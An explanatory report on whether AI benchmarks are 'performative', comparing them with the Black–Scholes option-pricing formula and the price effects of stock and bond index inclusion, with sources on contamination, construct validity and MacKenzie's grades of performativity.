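# How AI benchmarks shape the capabilities that get built

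## What is an AI benchmark, and what does it mean to call a measure performative?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Researchers cite benchmark scores to show that a new method works, and companies print them in product announcements. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks in several key provisions. When so many people act on benchmark scores, the scores may affect which models developers build as well as record how good the models are. Sociologists of finance call theories and measures with this kind of effect "performative", and they and their critics have argued since the late 1990s over what the word should cover.

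### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces modern benchmarks to the disappointment that followed early promises in AI. In 1966, for example, the field's pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer, a task that turned out to need decades. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had paid for much of this early work and could not tell whether the research had made any progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public data and is scored on data they have not seen.

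Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, which defines what the model must predict; a dataset, split into training and test portions; a metric, which scores the model's answers; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the models.

Take MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits from 1998. One item is a small greyscale picture of, say, a 7, stored with its correct answer, the label. The model receives the picture without the label and has to answer with a digit from 0 to 9. An answer of 7 counts as an error of 0, and any other answer as an error of 1. The evaluator does this for every picture in the test set and takes the average:

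error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test items, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the rule that compares the answer with the label. Accuracy, the figure on the leaderboard, is one minus the error. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 misread digits in every 10,000.

Researchers use the model's average score on the test pictures to estimate how it would do on new ones. The estimate is good if the test pictures played no part in making the model, if they are independent draws from the same population as the new pictures, and if there are enough of them. Any larger conclusion, such as that the model can recognise images in general, needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to write those assumptions down and give evidence for them.

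Tests for language models follow the format less strictly. MMLU, a widely used one, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subject areas, but developers train their models on huge general collections of text rather than a matching set of practice questions. The leaderboard has also become less formal. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that company press releases and blog posts now largely define the state of the art, meaning the best score reported so far. They counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one company, which limits comparison between companies.

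### What can go wrong with a score

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. MNIST reached that point some time ago. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark's validity as a stock that progress in AI uses up, and argues that the human judgment needed to replenish it is scarce.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling answers it seems to work out, so its score no longer predicts how it will do on new questions. This can happen without cheating, because many popular test sets are public and never change.

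Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where the standard worry is whether an intelligence test measures intelligence. Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, describes how Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and listed its MMLU score of 90% under the heading "general", against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. The score has construct validity under that heading only if answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions measures general ability. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many rest on unclear definitions or weak analytical methods.

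Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the law to AI, arguing that benchmarks turn performance into an explicit target and that people can then exploit the metric. The law describes a tendency, so each benchmark has to be checked individually for this problem.

### From speech acts to markets

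The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who at first distinguished sentences that describe something from sentences that do something. "The door is open" describes something and is true or false, while saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet. The bet can fail if nobody accepts it, but it cannot be false. According to Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Austin later gave up this division because saying "the door is open" also does something, such as informing or reminding somebody. He replaced it with a distinction between what people do *in* saying something (betting, threatening) and what they bring about *by* saying it (alarming the listener).

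In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, which in his view "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He defined economics very broadly, to include every activity aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets, inside or outside universities. This breadth makes it tempting to extend the idea to AI, because a benchmark is also equipment that people use both to run a competition and to study it.

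Callon's claim is hard to test as it stands. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie split it into grades in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). He wrote only about economics, so the traffic app and the right-hand column below are this report's illustrations of how the grades apply outside economics.

| Grade | What it requires | A traffic app | An AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory or measure in practice | A driver checks the app, then takes her usual road | A developer reports its score |
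| Effective | The use makes a difference to what happens | Drivers follow the app down a street that used to be quiet | A developer trains a different model because of the benchmark |
| Barnesian | The use makes the world more like the depiction | The app marks a lane as the main route, drivers follow it, and it becomes the main route | Work towards the test makes the score a better sign of the ability |
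| Counterperformative | The use makes the world less like the depiction | The app shows a road as clear, everyone takes it, and it jams | Work towards the test makes the score a worse sign of the ability |

Every case of effective performativity is also a case of generic performativity, and Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are opposite kinds of effective performativity. "Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes, who stressed how much of social life validates itself. For example, a metal disc is money because people treat it as money. MacKenzie's best-known candidate for Barnesian performativity is a formula for pricing options. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the formula came to fit the market partly because the market changed.

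The idea of performativity fits benchmarks loosely in one respect. A pricing formula describes prices, so one can check whether prices moved towards it. A benchmark describes nothing so definite, but it relies on an assumption, for example that a system good at chemistry exam questions is good at chemistry. Training can make that assumption truer or less true. On this reading, Goodhart's law is more or less an older name for counterperformativity, the case where training makes the assumption less true.

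Effective performativity is harder to establish than generic performativity. MacKenzie warns that people's use of a theory doesn't prove that the use changed anything. The theory may only be a commentary on a process that would have come out the same way without it. Two historians of economics, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, suggested roughly this about the celebrated use of game theory in American auctions of radio spectrum. Ideally one would compare the same process with and without the theory, but real cases nearly always differ in other ways as well, so any conclusion remains partly conjecture. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, adds that the weakest sense of "performative" is too easy to satisfy, since any social practice is "performed" by the people who take part in it. By that standard, benchmarks are performative because every large developer reports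 scores, which is true but not very informative.

Some philosophers think the word "performative" should have kept Austin's meaning. Uskali Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that saying "I promise" is the act of promising, whereas publishing an economic model doesn't by itself make a market. People have to learn the model, believe it and act on it, which is ordinary cause and effect. Ortmann replies that Austin's scheme always included what people bring about by speaking, but also criticizes MacKenzie's grades of performativity. If traders are part of the market, Ortmann argues, they could hardly take up a new model without changing the market at least a little.

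Benchmarks involve both of the relations that Mäki distinguishes, the constitutive and the causal. The model with the best reported score on a benchmark is, by convention, the state of the art on it, much as saying "I promise" is promising. The claim that a benchmark leads a developer to move staff and computing power towards it is causal, so it needs causal evidence even if the effect is called performative.

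### Bad measurement, gaming and steering

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the familiar complaints about benchmarks: fixed tests narrow research, competition encourages gaming, and researchers end up building models that suit the test. These complaints are usually made together, but it helps to consider them separately because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

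One claim about benchmarks is that they measure badly, so scores are a poor guide to ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many established benchmarks do not measure what they are claimed to measure. A second claim is that developers game benchmarks by raising scores without improving the underlying ability. A third is that benchmarks change what developers build, meaning that developers would have built something different without them.

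A benchmark can steer AI development even when it measures accurately and nobody cheats. Suppose a mathematics test for AI models has new questions each month, only the organisers see them in advance, and mathematicians agree that it measures mathematical ability. A developer that would have spent the year on a model for drafting contracts works on mathematics instead, because there is a ranking for mathematics. Its score rises because its model has become better at mathematics. The world now has a better mathematical model and a worse contract-drafting model than it would have had without the test.

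Something close to this may have happened in biology. CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, began in 1994, and in 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed earlier methods on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research. The models' ability was real, but the prize does not show whether the same people would have worked on proteins without the contest.

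A company might also finish a model, run it on dozens of tests, some of them poor or contaminated, and advertise only the few on which it looks best. That would mislead customers without having changed the model. Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in company announcements now serve more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measuring tools. To the extent that companies choose their benchmarks after training, this is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks steer development, although a good story about one model could still influence what rival companies train next.

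*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) gives a reason to expect benchmarks to steer research even when everyone is honest. Anyone who writes a test of "reasoning" or "learning" first has to decide what that ability consists of. Researchers who then work on the test adopt that decision, often without noticing that there was one.

### How much, and compared with what

Benchmarks also differ in how strongly they steer development, which MacKenzie's grades do not capture. The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen treats performativity as a matter of degree in *Performative Power in Science*. In his example, nothing happens if he predicts that a bank will collapse tomorrow, but if a respected economic institute makes the same prediction on the news, customers may rush to withdraw their money. The institute has more of what he calls performative power, which depends on how many people a prediction or other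 representation reaches, how far they accept it, and how relevant it is to what they care about and can do. All three have to be present, so a forecast about a cryptocurrency does nothing if it reaches only people who would never buy any.

Van Basshuysen measures this power against a baseline, which is the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had issued the representation. For example, a recession has some chance of happening without any forecast. A gloomy forecast may raise that chance, and a cheerful one may lower it. The further the chance moves from the baseline across the range of possible forecasts, the greater the forecaster's power. Sometimes the outcome changes suddenly at a tipping point. A bank can pay out a certain number of worried customers, but it fails if too many more withdraw their money. Van Basshuysen admits that the baseline is hard to estimate, since nobody observes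 what would have happened without the forecast.

Reach is the easiest of the three to check, and it varies widely among benchmarks. In the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, 38.5% of benchmarks appeared in only one model release, while a few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in many. If benchmarks do influence AI development, a small number of them probably have most of that influence. Acceptance and relevance are harder to observe because they depend on whether developers and their customers believe a score and stand to gain or lose by it.

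Van Basshuysen worries about performative power when it is out of proportion to quality, but he doesn't think it is bad in itself. He gives the example of the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who found that public debt above 90% of national income is associated with shrinking economies. Politicians used the finding to justify austerity before a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in it. The equivalent in AI would be a benchmark that every developer trains towards even though it measures its subject poorly.

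Work that applies these ideas directly to AI benchmarks is recent and scattered. Grill (2024) uses the phrase "performativity of tests" mainly to mean that companies use scores to persuade the public and investors. This is closer to performing for an audience than to MacKenzie's comparison of a process with and without a theory. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that scholars have called benchmarks "political, performative, and generative", and Baack and colleagues read Alexander Campolo's account of benchmarking culture as describing a performative act. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) use MacKenzie's grades and claim at least effective performativity, but for models already used in public institutions. One example is a system that ranks cases for a prosecutor's office and so changes which evidence anyone examines.

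## How did an option-pricing formula change the options market?

The best-documented case of performativity is the Black–Scholes formula, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 as a way to calculate what a stock option should cost. The first exchange devoted entirely to options opened in Chicago that year. Traders there began using the formula, and within a few years prices matched it closely. Prices stopped matching it after the stock market crash of October 1987, although traders kept using versions of it. MacKenzie argues that people's use of the formula helped produce the close match and may also have helped end it.

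### What the formula does

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a set date. Suppose the strike price is 100 and the date is three months away. If the share is worth 112 on that date, the holder buys it for 100, a gain of 12 before subtracting what she paid for the option. If the share is worth 90, she lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price.

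MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, explain how Black, Scholes and their colleague Robert C. Merton worked out what an option should cost by showing that one can copy it using shares and borrowed money. In a simplified case, a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow, and borrowing is free. A call with a strike price of 100 will therefore pay either 10 or nothing. Someone who borrows 45 and adds 5 of her own can buy half a share. Tomorrow her half share will be worth 55 or 45, and after repaying the loan she will have 10 or nothing, exactly what the option pays. The copy costs her 5 however likely the share is to rise, so the option should cost 5 too. If it cost 6, traders would sell options, buy copies and keep the difference without any risk.

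Real share prices move all the time, so the owner of a copy has to keep adjusting it. For a share that pays no dividends, the same reasoning leads to this price for a call:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K is the strike price, T is the number of years until the option expires, r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ is the share's volatility, which measures how widely its price swings over a year. N(d) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below d.

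The derivation assumes that share prices follow a random walk with bell-curve steps and one constant volatility, which makes very large moves extremely rare. It also assumes that trading costs nothing and that everyone can borrow at the riskless rate. These assumptions were plainly untrue of real markets in 1973.

If the share price and strike price are both 100, the option has three months to run, volatility is 20% and the interest rate is zero, then σ√T is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. So d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is −0.05. The two probabilities are 0.51994 and 0.48006, and the option is worth 100 × (0.51994 − 0.48006) = 3.99.

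A trader can look up every input except volatility, which depends on future price swings. But she can run the formula backwards from the option's market price. If the option in the example trades at 5, a volatility of 20% gives too low a price, and by trying higher figures she will find that about 25% gives the right one. Traders call this figure the implied volatility.

Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on that share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. The formula therefore predicts a flat line on a graph of implied volatility against strike price, and most of the argument about performativity depends on this prediction.

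### The formula reaches Chicago

Options had a bad name long before 1973. Many people regarded buying one as a bet on the share price. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) records bans in Britain from 1734 and again from 1834, in France from 1806 and in Illinois from 1874. When the Chicago Board of Trade asked for permission to open an options exchange, one regulator compared options to "marijuana and thalidomide". The Board hired a consultancy, Nathan Associates, which hired well-known economists. The consultancy's 1969 report argued that investors are better off with more strategies to choose from.

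MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, consider this help from economists crucial to the creation of the exchange. The formula came too late for the 1969 report, so the case for opening the exchange rested on other economics, but the formula could still help the exchange grow. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, credits it with the later disappearance of the gambling issue: "I think Black–Scholes made it fall away". This is an insider's recollection and is hard to check.

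The exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the first day. By his account, calls were trading 30–40% above those prices, so he rang Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask for more money to trade with, because if the formula was right, he could make a fortune selling overpriced options.

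Few traders could call Scholes, but they could subscribe to the printed sheets of theoretical prices that Black sold. Some traders quoted prices straight from the sheets. Black (1976), in *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, told subscribers that the formula's value and the market price rarely matched exactly. One explanation he offered was that the formula's value was correct, which would make the market price worth trading against.

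His instructions also explained how to do this with a technique called spreading. Continuing the example, suppose a second call on the same share has the same end date but a strike price of 110. It trades at 0.95, which implies a volatility of 20%, while the first call trades at 5, which implies 25%. One share can't have two volatilities over the same three months, so according to the formula the first call is expensive compared with the second. A subscriber sells the first and buys the second. If enough subscribers do the same, the first price falls, the second rises, and the two implied volatilities move closer together, so the traders' belief that the graph should be flat makes it flatter.

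The formula also changed how traders talked. There could be dozens or hundreds of options on one share, and implied volatility let traders compare them on a single scale. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago firm founded in 1977, a manager would tell the morning meeting that the firm needed to buy some volatility, or had bought too much the day before. MacKenzie and Bamford consider this change in language the formula's clearest effect. It is good evidence that the formula influenced the market, but not that it made prices fit the formula more closely.

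### How closely prices fitted

MacKenzie's evidence on how well the formula fit market prices comes mainly from tests by Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options. Rubinstein wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of volatility. He took two options on the same asset with the same end date and different strike prices, tried every possible volatility, and found the one at which the formula came closest to both market prices. The error that remains is the smallest the formula can make on that pair, whatever the true volatility is. For the two calls above, the formula comes closest at a volatility of about 21%, where it gives prices of 4.21 and 1.10. Both differ from the market prices by about 16%, so the formula fits this pair badly.

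Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, gives the following results for real options.

| Period | Options | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Calls on 30 large companies' shares | about 2% |
| 1986 | Calls on the S&P 500 share index | 0.7% |
| 1987 | Same | 1.6% |
| 1988 | Same | 7.0% |
| 1989 | Same | 7.7% |
| 1990 | Same | 11.2% |
| 1991 | Same | 13.1% |
| 1992 | Same | 15.3% |

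The index figures are medians of daily comparisons between two calls, one with a strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above it. In 1986, implied volatility was nearly flat, falling from roughly 18.5% at the low strike price to 17% at the high one. In 1992, it fell from 19% to 12.5%.

An error of 2% is small for social science, but it took work to measure. According to MacKenzie, Rubinstein discarded all trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day because he thought prices at those times were artificial. Even in the middle of the day there was often no single price to test. In one case Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50 while the same option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, so he had to use averages. In 1985 he also reported small but systematic departures from the formula. After a long period these switched direction, which no rival formula could explain.

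Gladstein's 30–40% and Rubinstein's 2% measure different things, so they don't show that the error shrank by more than nine-tenths. Gladstein compared the general level of prices on one day with theoretical prices that depended on somebody's estimate of volatility. Rubinstein's test removes that estimate and checks only whether options are consistent with one another. The two figures are therefore better evidence that prices fitted the formula by the late 1970s than that they had moved towards it since 1973.

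### The crash of October 1987

During the 1980s many large investors bought a service called portfolio insurance to protect their gains from a rising market. Put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price, would have limited their losses, but puts were expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland had realised that investors could instead copy a put, using the method behind the Black–Scholes formula, by holding a mixture of shares and cash and adjusting it as prices moved.

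The copy requires its owner to sell when prices fall. With the same figures as before (three months, 20% volatility, no interest), an investor who wants a floor of 100 under 1,000 shares should hold about 520 of them when the price is 100. If the price drops at once to 95, she should hold 322, at 90 she should hold 158, and at 80 only 15. One investor can do this without moving the price. The formula's derivation assumes she can always sell at the going price, but she can't when many large funds have to sell at the same moment. Their sales push the price down, which requires them to sell more.

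On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its worst day ever. The S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and the index futures that portfolio insurers mostly used fell by 29%. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he made all the sales the method required, prices would "go to zero". Rubinstein and Jens Jackwerth later calculated that, under the formula's assumptions, the probability of the 29% fall was 10 to the power of −160, which is effectively zero.

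After the crash, the flat line disappeared. Options with low strike prices now had clearly higher implied volatilities than options with high strike prices, a pattern traders call the skew. A put with a strike price far below the current market pays off only if the market plunges, and buyers were now willing to pay much more for that protection. Rubinstein called this "crash-o-phobia". He pointed out that anyone who held such puts through the week of the crash would have made huge profits.

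The skew has never gone away. MacKenzie and Bamford call the reason a complex question and leave it open. The simplest explanation is that traders learned that markets crash more often than the bell curve predicts, and that selling protection at the old price would mean taking on a risk everybody now knows about. Rubinstein's figures also suggest that the change was gradual. The error grew every year until 1992, whereas a mere fright would probably have made it jump in 1988 and then shrink.

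### Did the formula undermine itself?

If portfolio insurance made the crash worse, people's use of option theory helped cause the event that made the theory stop fitting prices. That would be an example of what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity.

MacKenzie argues that portfolio insurance worsened the crash and that the crash brought about the skew. The second claim is plausible from the timing alone. The first is harder to show, and MacKenzie thinks it is impossible to say how much worse portfolio insurance made the crash. People in finance disagreed about its role. *Nobel Winning Strategy Criticized*, a press report from soon after Scholes and Merton won the Nobel prize in 1997, describes the views of the investment manager Bruce Jacobs, who blamed the crash on portfolio insurance. Scholes and others rejected his broader claim that option theory leads to strategies that make markets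 highly volatile, but many of the people interviewed agreed that portfolio insurance had made the crash at least somewhat worse. If portfolio insurance had played no part, the skew would still show that the formula was wrong about crashes, but not that using the formula had made it wrong.

MacKenzie and Bamford find a different kind of counterperformativity in the banking crisis of 2007–08, and it is closer to the usual worry about AI benchmarks. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade bundles of mortgages and other debts. They published the details of the models and let banks download them as software. Risky debts pay more interest than safe ones, so banks searched for the highest-paying bundle that the software would still grade as safe, and in one case automated the search. The mix of grades stayed much the same while the debts inside the bundles got worse. Securities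 built on risky mortgages later defaulted at around a hundred times the rate that Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford consider that assumption defensible on past experience. They think it failed because it allowed banks to build securities that would default more often than it predicted. The portfolio insurers of 1987, by contrast, were using a model for its intended purpose, and the trouble came from how many of them did so at once.

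People sometimes choose a model with these effects in mind. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and it requires deposits to cover possible losses. If it estimated risk with a bell curve, one day of extreme price moves would raise the estimate sharply, and the corporation would have to demand large extra deposits just when its members were short of cash. That could make prices swing even more. To avoid this, the corporation switched to a model in which extreme days are normal, so that its demands would jump less when one came.

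### Accurate, or made accurate?

Critics of MacKenzie, including the management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss, have a simpler explanation for why the formula fit prices well before 1987. They argue that it was roughly right to begin with, and that prices moved toward it because trading became cheaper and more competitive. Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah raise similar doubts about the spectrum auctions.

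Before 1973, brokers sold options one at a time on varying terms, often to members of the public who had no easy way to compare prices. The exchange that opened that year standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to sell them, which would probably have brought high prices down even without a formula. Trading surged when the exchange opened, but Mixon (2009) compared option pricing before and after and found that not every aspect of pricing changed as sharply. He concludes that the exchange directly caused the growth in trading, and that the formula refined methods traders were already using.

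MacKenzie concedes part of this. The formula was published at almost the same time as the exchange opened, so he and Bamford think nobody can be certain how much each contributed to the early fall in prices. They also accept that the formula was at most one cause of the fall in trading costs.

MacKenzie's case is stronger on the flat line. More competition explains why options got cheaper, but it less easily explains why prices at different strikes came to imply a single volatility. Subscribers following Black's instructions looked for exactly the differences in implied volatility that Rubinstein later tested for and found to be small. MacKenzie therefore suggests that traders who used the formula helped it pass its most important test.

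He also answers the suggestion that the formula was simply the right way to price options and that traders took a few years to learn it. If so, the fit should have lasted, and it didn't. A critic could reply that traders learned from the crash about a danger they had overlooked, so only the later prices were right. But then the earlier prices were wrong, and a formula that all the traders used would explain why so many of them made the same mistake. Some evidence from index options supports this. Before the crash, their prices fitted the formula reasonably well, but they look mistaken compared with how the index had moved over the years.

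The economist Nicolas Brisset objects instead that the formula never fulfilled itself, and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory. He seems right about the theory's assumptions, since real share prices were never free of crashes. But option prices did fit the formula in 1986, to within 1% on Rubinstein's test. In any case, MacKenzie's claim is limited, since he says that option theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true".

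MacKenzie's ideal comparison, here between prices with and without the formula, would be the most useful evidence of whether the formula was already accurate or people made it accurate by using it. If it was already accurate, prices should have fitted it about as well before traders had it, or in markets where they ignored it. If its use mattered, the fit should be closest where traders relied on it most. Mixon's work is a step towards such a comparison, and it supports the critics more than MacKenzie. Two other kinds of evidence support MacKenzie, though neither is conclusive. One is whether the fit appears in the particular features that users act on, as it did with the flat line. The other is whether prices fit the model better than the facts justify, as they apparently did before the crash.

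The two explanations can both be partly true. MacKenzie doesn't believe that traders could have made prices match just any formula. He imagines a case in which Black and Scholes made an algebra mistake and published values that were double or half the correct ones. Traders who relied on those values would have steadily lost money to anyone who noticed, and would soon have given up the formula. So the formula had to be roughly right for traders to keep using it, but their trading could still pull prices closer to it.

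AI benchmarks have no check this quick. A developer that trains its models to do well on a poor benchmark may win customers with the high score, and a rival that spots the flaw can't profit from it directly. A bad benchmark could therefore guide development for longer than a bad pricing formula could guide trading.

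## How do stock and bond indices direct investment?

A stock index resembles an AI benchmark more than an option-pricing formula does, because an index is a measure and the formula is a theory. The S&P 500 combines the share prices of about 500 large American companies into one number. For most of their history, indices were just news. Charles Dow, who devised the first one in the late nineteenth century, also created *The Wall Street Journal*. Investors could act on the number or ignore it. That changed when large sums moved into funds that copy an index.

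An index fund holds the same shares as an index, in the same proportions. These funds charge low fees, and most managers who pick shares themselves fail to beat the index over long periods. *Steering capital* (Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2019) reports that from 2006 to 2018 investors took almost $3.2 trillion out of funds whose managers pick shares, and put more than $3.1 trillion into index funds. The manager of an index fund leaves the choice of shares to the index provider, the company that compiles the index. The paper quotes the financial journalist John Authers as saying that indices now move markets as well as measure them.

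### One company joins an index

Suppose funds worth $100 billion copy an index, and a new company will make up 1% of it. The funds have to buy $1 billion of its shares, whatever their managers think of the price, and sell $1 billion of their other shares to pay for them. When a company leaves the index, the funds sell all their shares in that company.

The AI developer Anthropic is a current example. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Nasdaq-100 index covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange. Newcomers used to wait at least three months to join, but Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026) has contained a "Fast Entry" rule since May. Under this rule, Nasdaq values a new company at the end of its seventh trading day. If the company would rank among the top 40 members, it normally joins after 15 trading days, and no other company has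 to leave.

Anthropic's seventh trading day was 30 November. On 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), Nasdaq announced that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, the day of the index's annual reshuffle. When Nasdaq sets a company's weight in the index, it counts at most three times the value of the shares that are free to trade, so a company worth $100 billion with a tenth of its shares on the market counts as worth $30 billion. Funds that track the index then buy enough shares to match the weight.

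More than $800 billion tracks the Nasdaq-100. Funds are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic's shares when it joins the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion in purchases, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *Feeding the Geese Again* (2026).

By the close on 3 December, before the announcement, Anthropic's shares had risen nearly 50% from their lowest close in six trading sessions. Anyone who had read the index's rules could work out that the company was likely to be added, so traders may have been buying ahead of the funds, but the shares may also have risen for other reasons. One company's price can't show which explanation is right, so economists average over hundreds of additions.

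### The price effect and its decline

Economists measure the effect as an abnormal return, which is the share's gain minus the index's gain over the same days. If a share rises 5% while the S&P 500 rises 1%, the abnormal return is 4%.

Andrei Shleifer (1986), in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?*, studied companies that joined the S&P 500 from September 1976 to 1983. Their shares rose about 3% when Standard & Poor's announced the change, and the gain lasted at least ten days. This is hard to explain if share prices reflect only what a company is worth. Joining an index doesn't raise a company's profits, and if index funds push the price too high, other investors should sell until it falls back.

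The theory could still hold if Standard & Poor's has information that investors lack, so that its choice of a company signals quality. Shleifer tested this using Standard & Poor's own bond ratings and found no relation between a company's rating and the size of the gain, which counts against at least one version of the idea. The gain was larger, however, when index funds bought more of the stock.

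In October 1989 Standard & Poor's began to announce changes to the S&P 500 a week ahead when it could. Lynch and Mendenhall (1997), in *New Evidence on Stock Price Effects*, found that the prices of added shares kept rising after the announcement and later lost only part of that gain. The temporary part of the gain therefore came from index funds buying the shares.

*The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) followed the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2020 and found that the average gain rose at first, as one would expect with the growth of index funds, but then shrank to almost nothing. The table gives average abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after the change. The two middle columns start in 1995.

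| Period | All additions | From outside S&P's indices | Up from the S&P MidCap | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | – | – | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.4% | 10.2% | 6.7% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | −12.4% |
| 2010–20 | about 1% | 5.4% | −1.8% | about 0 |

The MidCap is Standard & Poor's index of medium-sized companies. When a company moves up from it to the S&P 500, funds that copy the MidCap have to sell the company's shares when S&P 500 funds have to buy them, and the two orders largely cancel out. Such moves made up 63% of additions to the S&P 500 in 2010–20.

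That accounts for only part of the decline. Greenwood and Sammon treat the price change as the product of two numbers:

price change = M × D

Here D is the share of the company that index funds buy, after subtracting what other index funds sell, and M is the percentage by which the price rises for each 1% bought. M fell from 6.75 in the late 1990s to 0.37 in 2010–20, and the main reason seems to be that other institutions now stand ready to sell. In 2020 S&P 500 funds bought on average 7.5% of each company that joined, yet institutions as a whole increased their holdings by only 0.65%, so most of the shares came from other institutions. Trading also became cheaper in general, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall in M.

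Traders might also have learned to guess the additions and buy early, which would move the gain to before the announcement. Greenwood and Sammon think this played a limited part. In the 20 trading days before an announcement, the average abnormal return rose only from 1.5% in the 1990s to 2.4% in the 2010s. Over 100 days it roughly doubled, to 18.7%, but Standard & Poor's may just have become more inclined to pick companies whose shares were doing well.

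The S&P 500 lost most of its effect on prices, mainly because investors knew that index funds would have to buy and prepared to sell to them. Performativity can wear off in this way once enough people expect it and can profit from it. In the options market, by contrast, traders seeking a profit pulled prices towards the Black–Scholes formula.

The price gain from joining the S&P 500 may not have disappeared entirely. Companies that joined from outside Standard & Poor's indices still gained an average of 5.4% in 2010–20. Greenwood and Sammon attribute this to Tesla, whose shares rose 53% between the announcement and its entry in 2020. But there were about 57 such companies, so Tesla can explain only about one percentage point of the average. The effect seems to have lasted longest for companies whose shares no other index funds had to sell.

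The index also still determines who owns a good part of each company, even when joining it hardly moves the share price. This has limited effect on the company, because funds mostly buy existing shares from other investors and the company receives nothing. Few companies sell new shares to the funds as they join, though CoStar raised about $750 million this way when it joined the S&P 500 in 2022. A higher share price would help a company raise money later, but on average joining an index no longer raises the price much.

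Bond indices are more directly connected to borrowing, because a government that issues a new bond receives the money. These indices commonly weight borrowers by how much they owe. If an index consists of $300 billion of one country's bonds and $100 billion of another's, a fund tracking it puts 25% of its money into the second country's bonds. If the second country then borrows another $100 billion, its share rises to 40%, and the fund has to buy more of its bonds just after its debt has grown. Petry and colleagues cite the journalist Paul Blustein, who calls such incentives "perverse". However, index funds are less common in bonds than in shares, because bonds are harder to trade and less alike.

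### Who decides what goes in

Petry and colleagues argue that index providers have acquired a kind of private authority, in that others treat their decisions as binding although no government gave them that power. In 2017 three firms, MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, each took about 26% of the industry's revenue. Their calculations are not hard to copy. One person in the industry compared indices to bottled water, because the products are nearly the same but the prices vary widely. The big firms' advantage is that switching away from them is expensive, because investors trust their names, have years of results measured against their indices, and trade futures contracts based on those indices.

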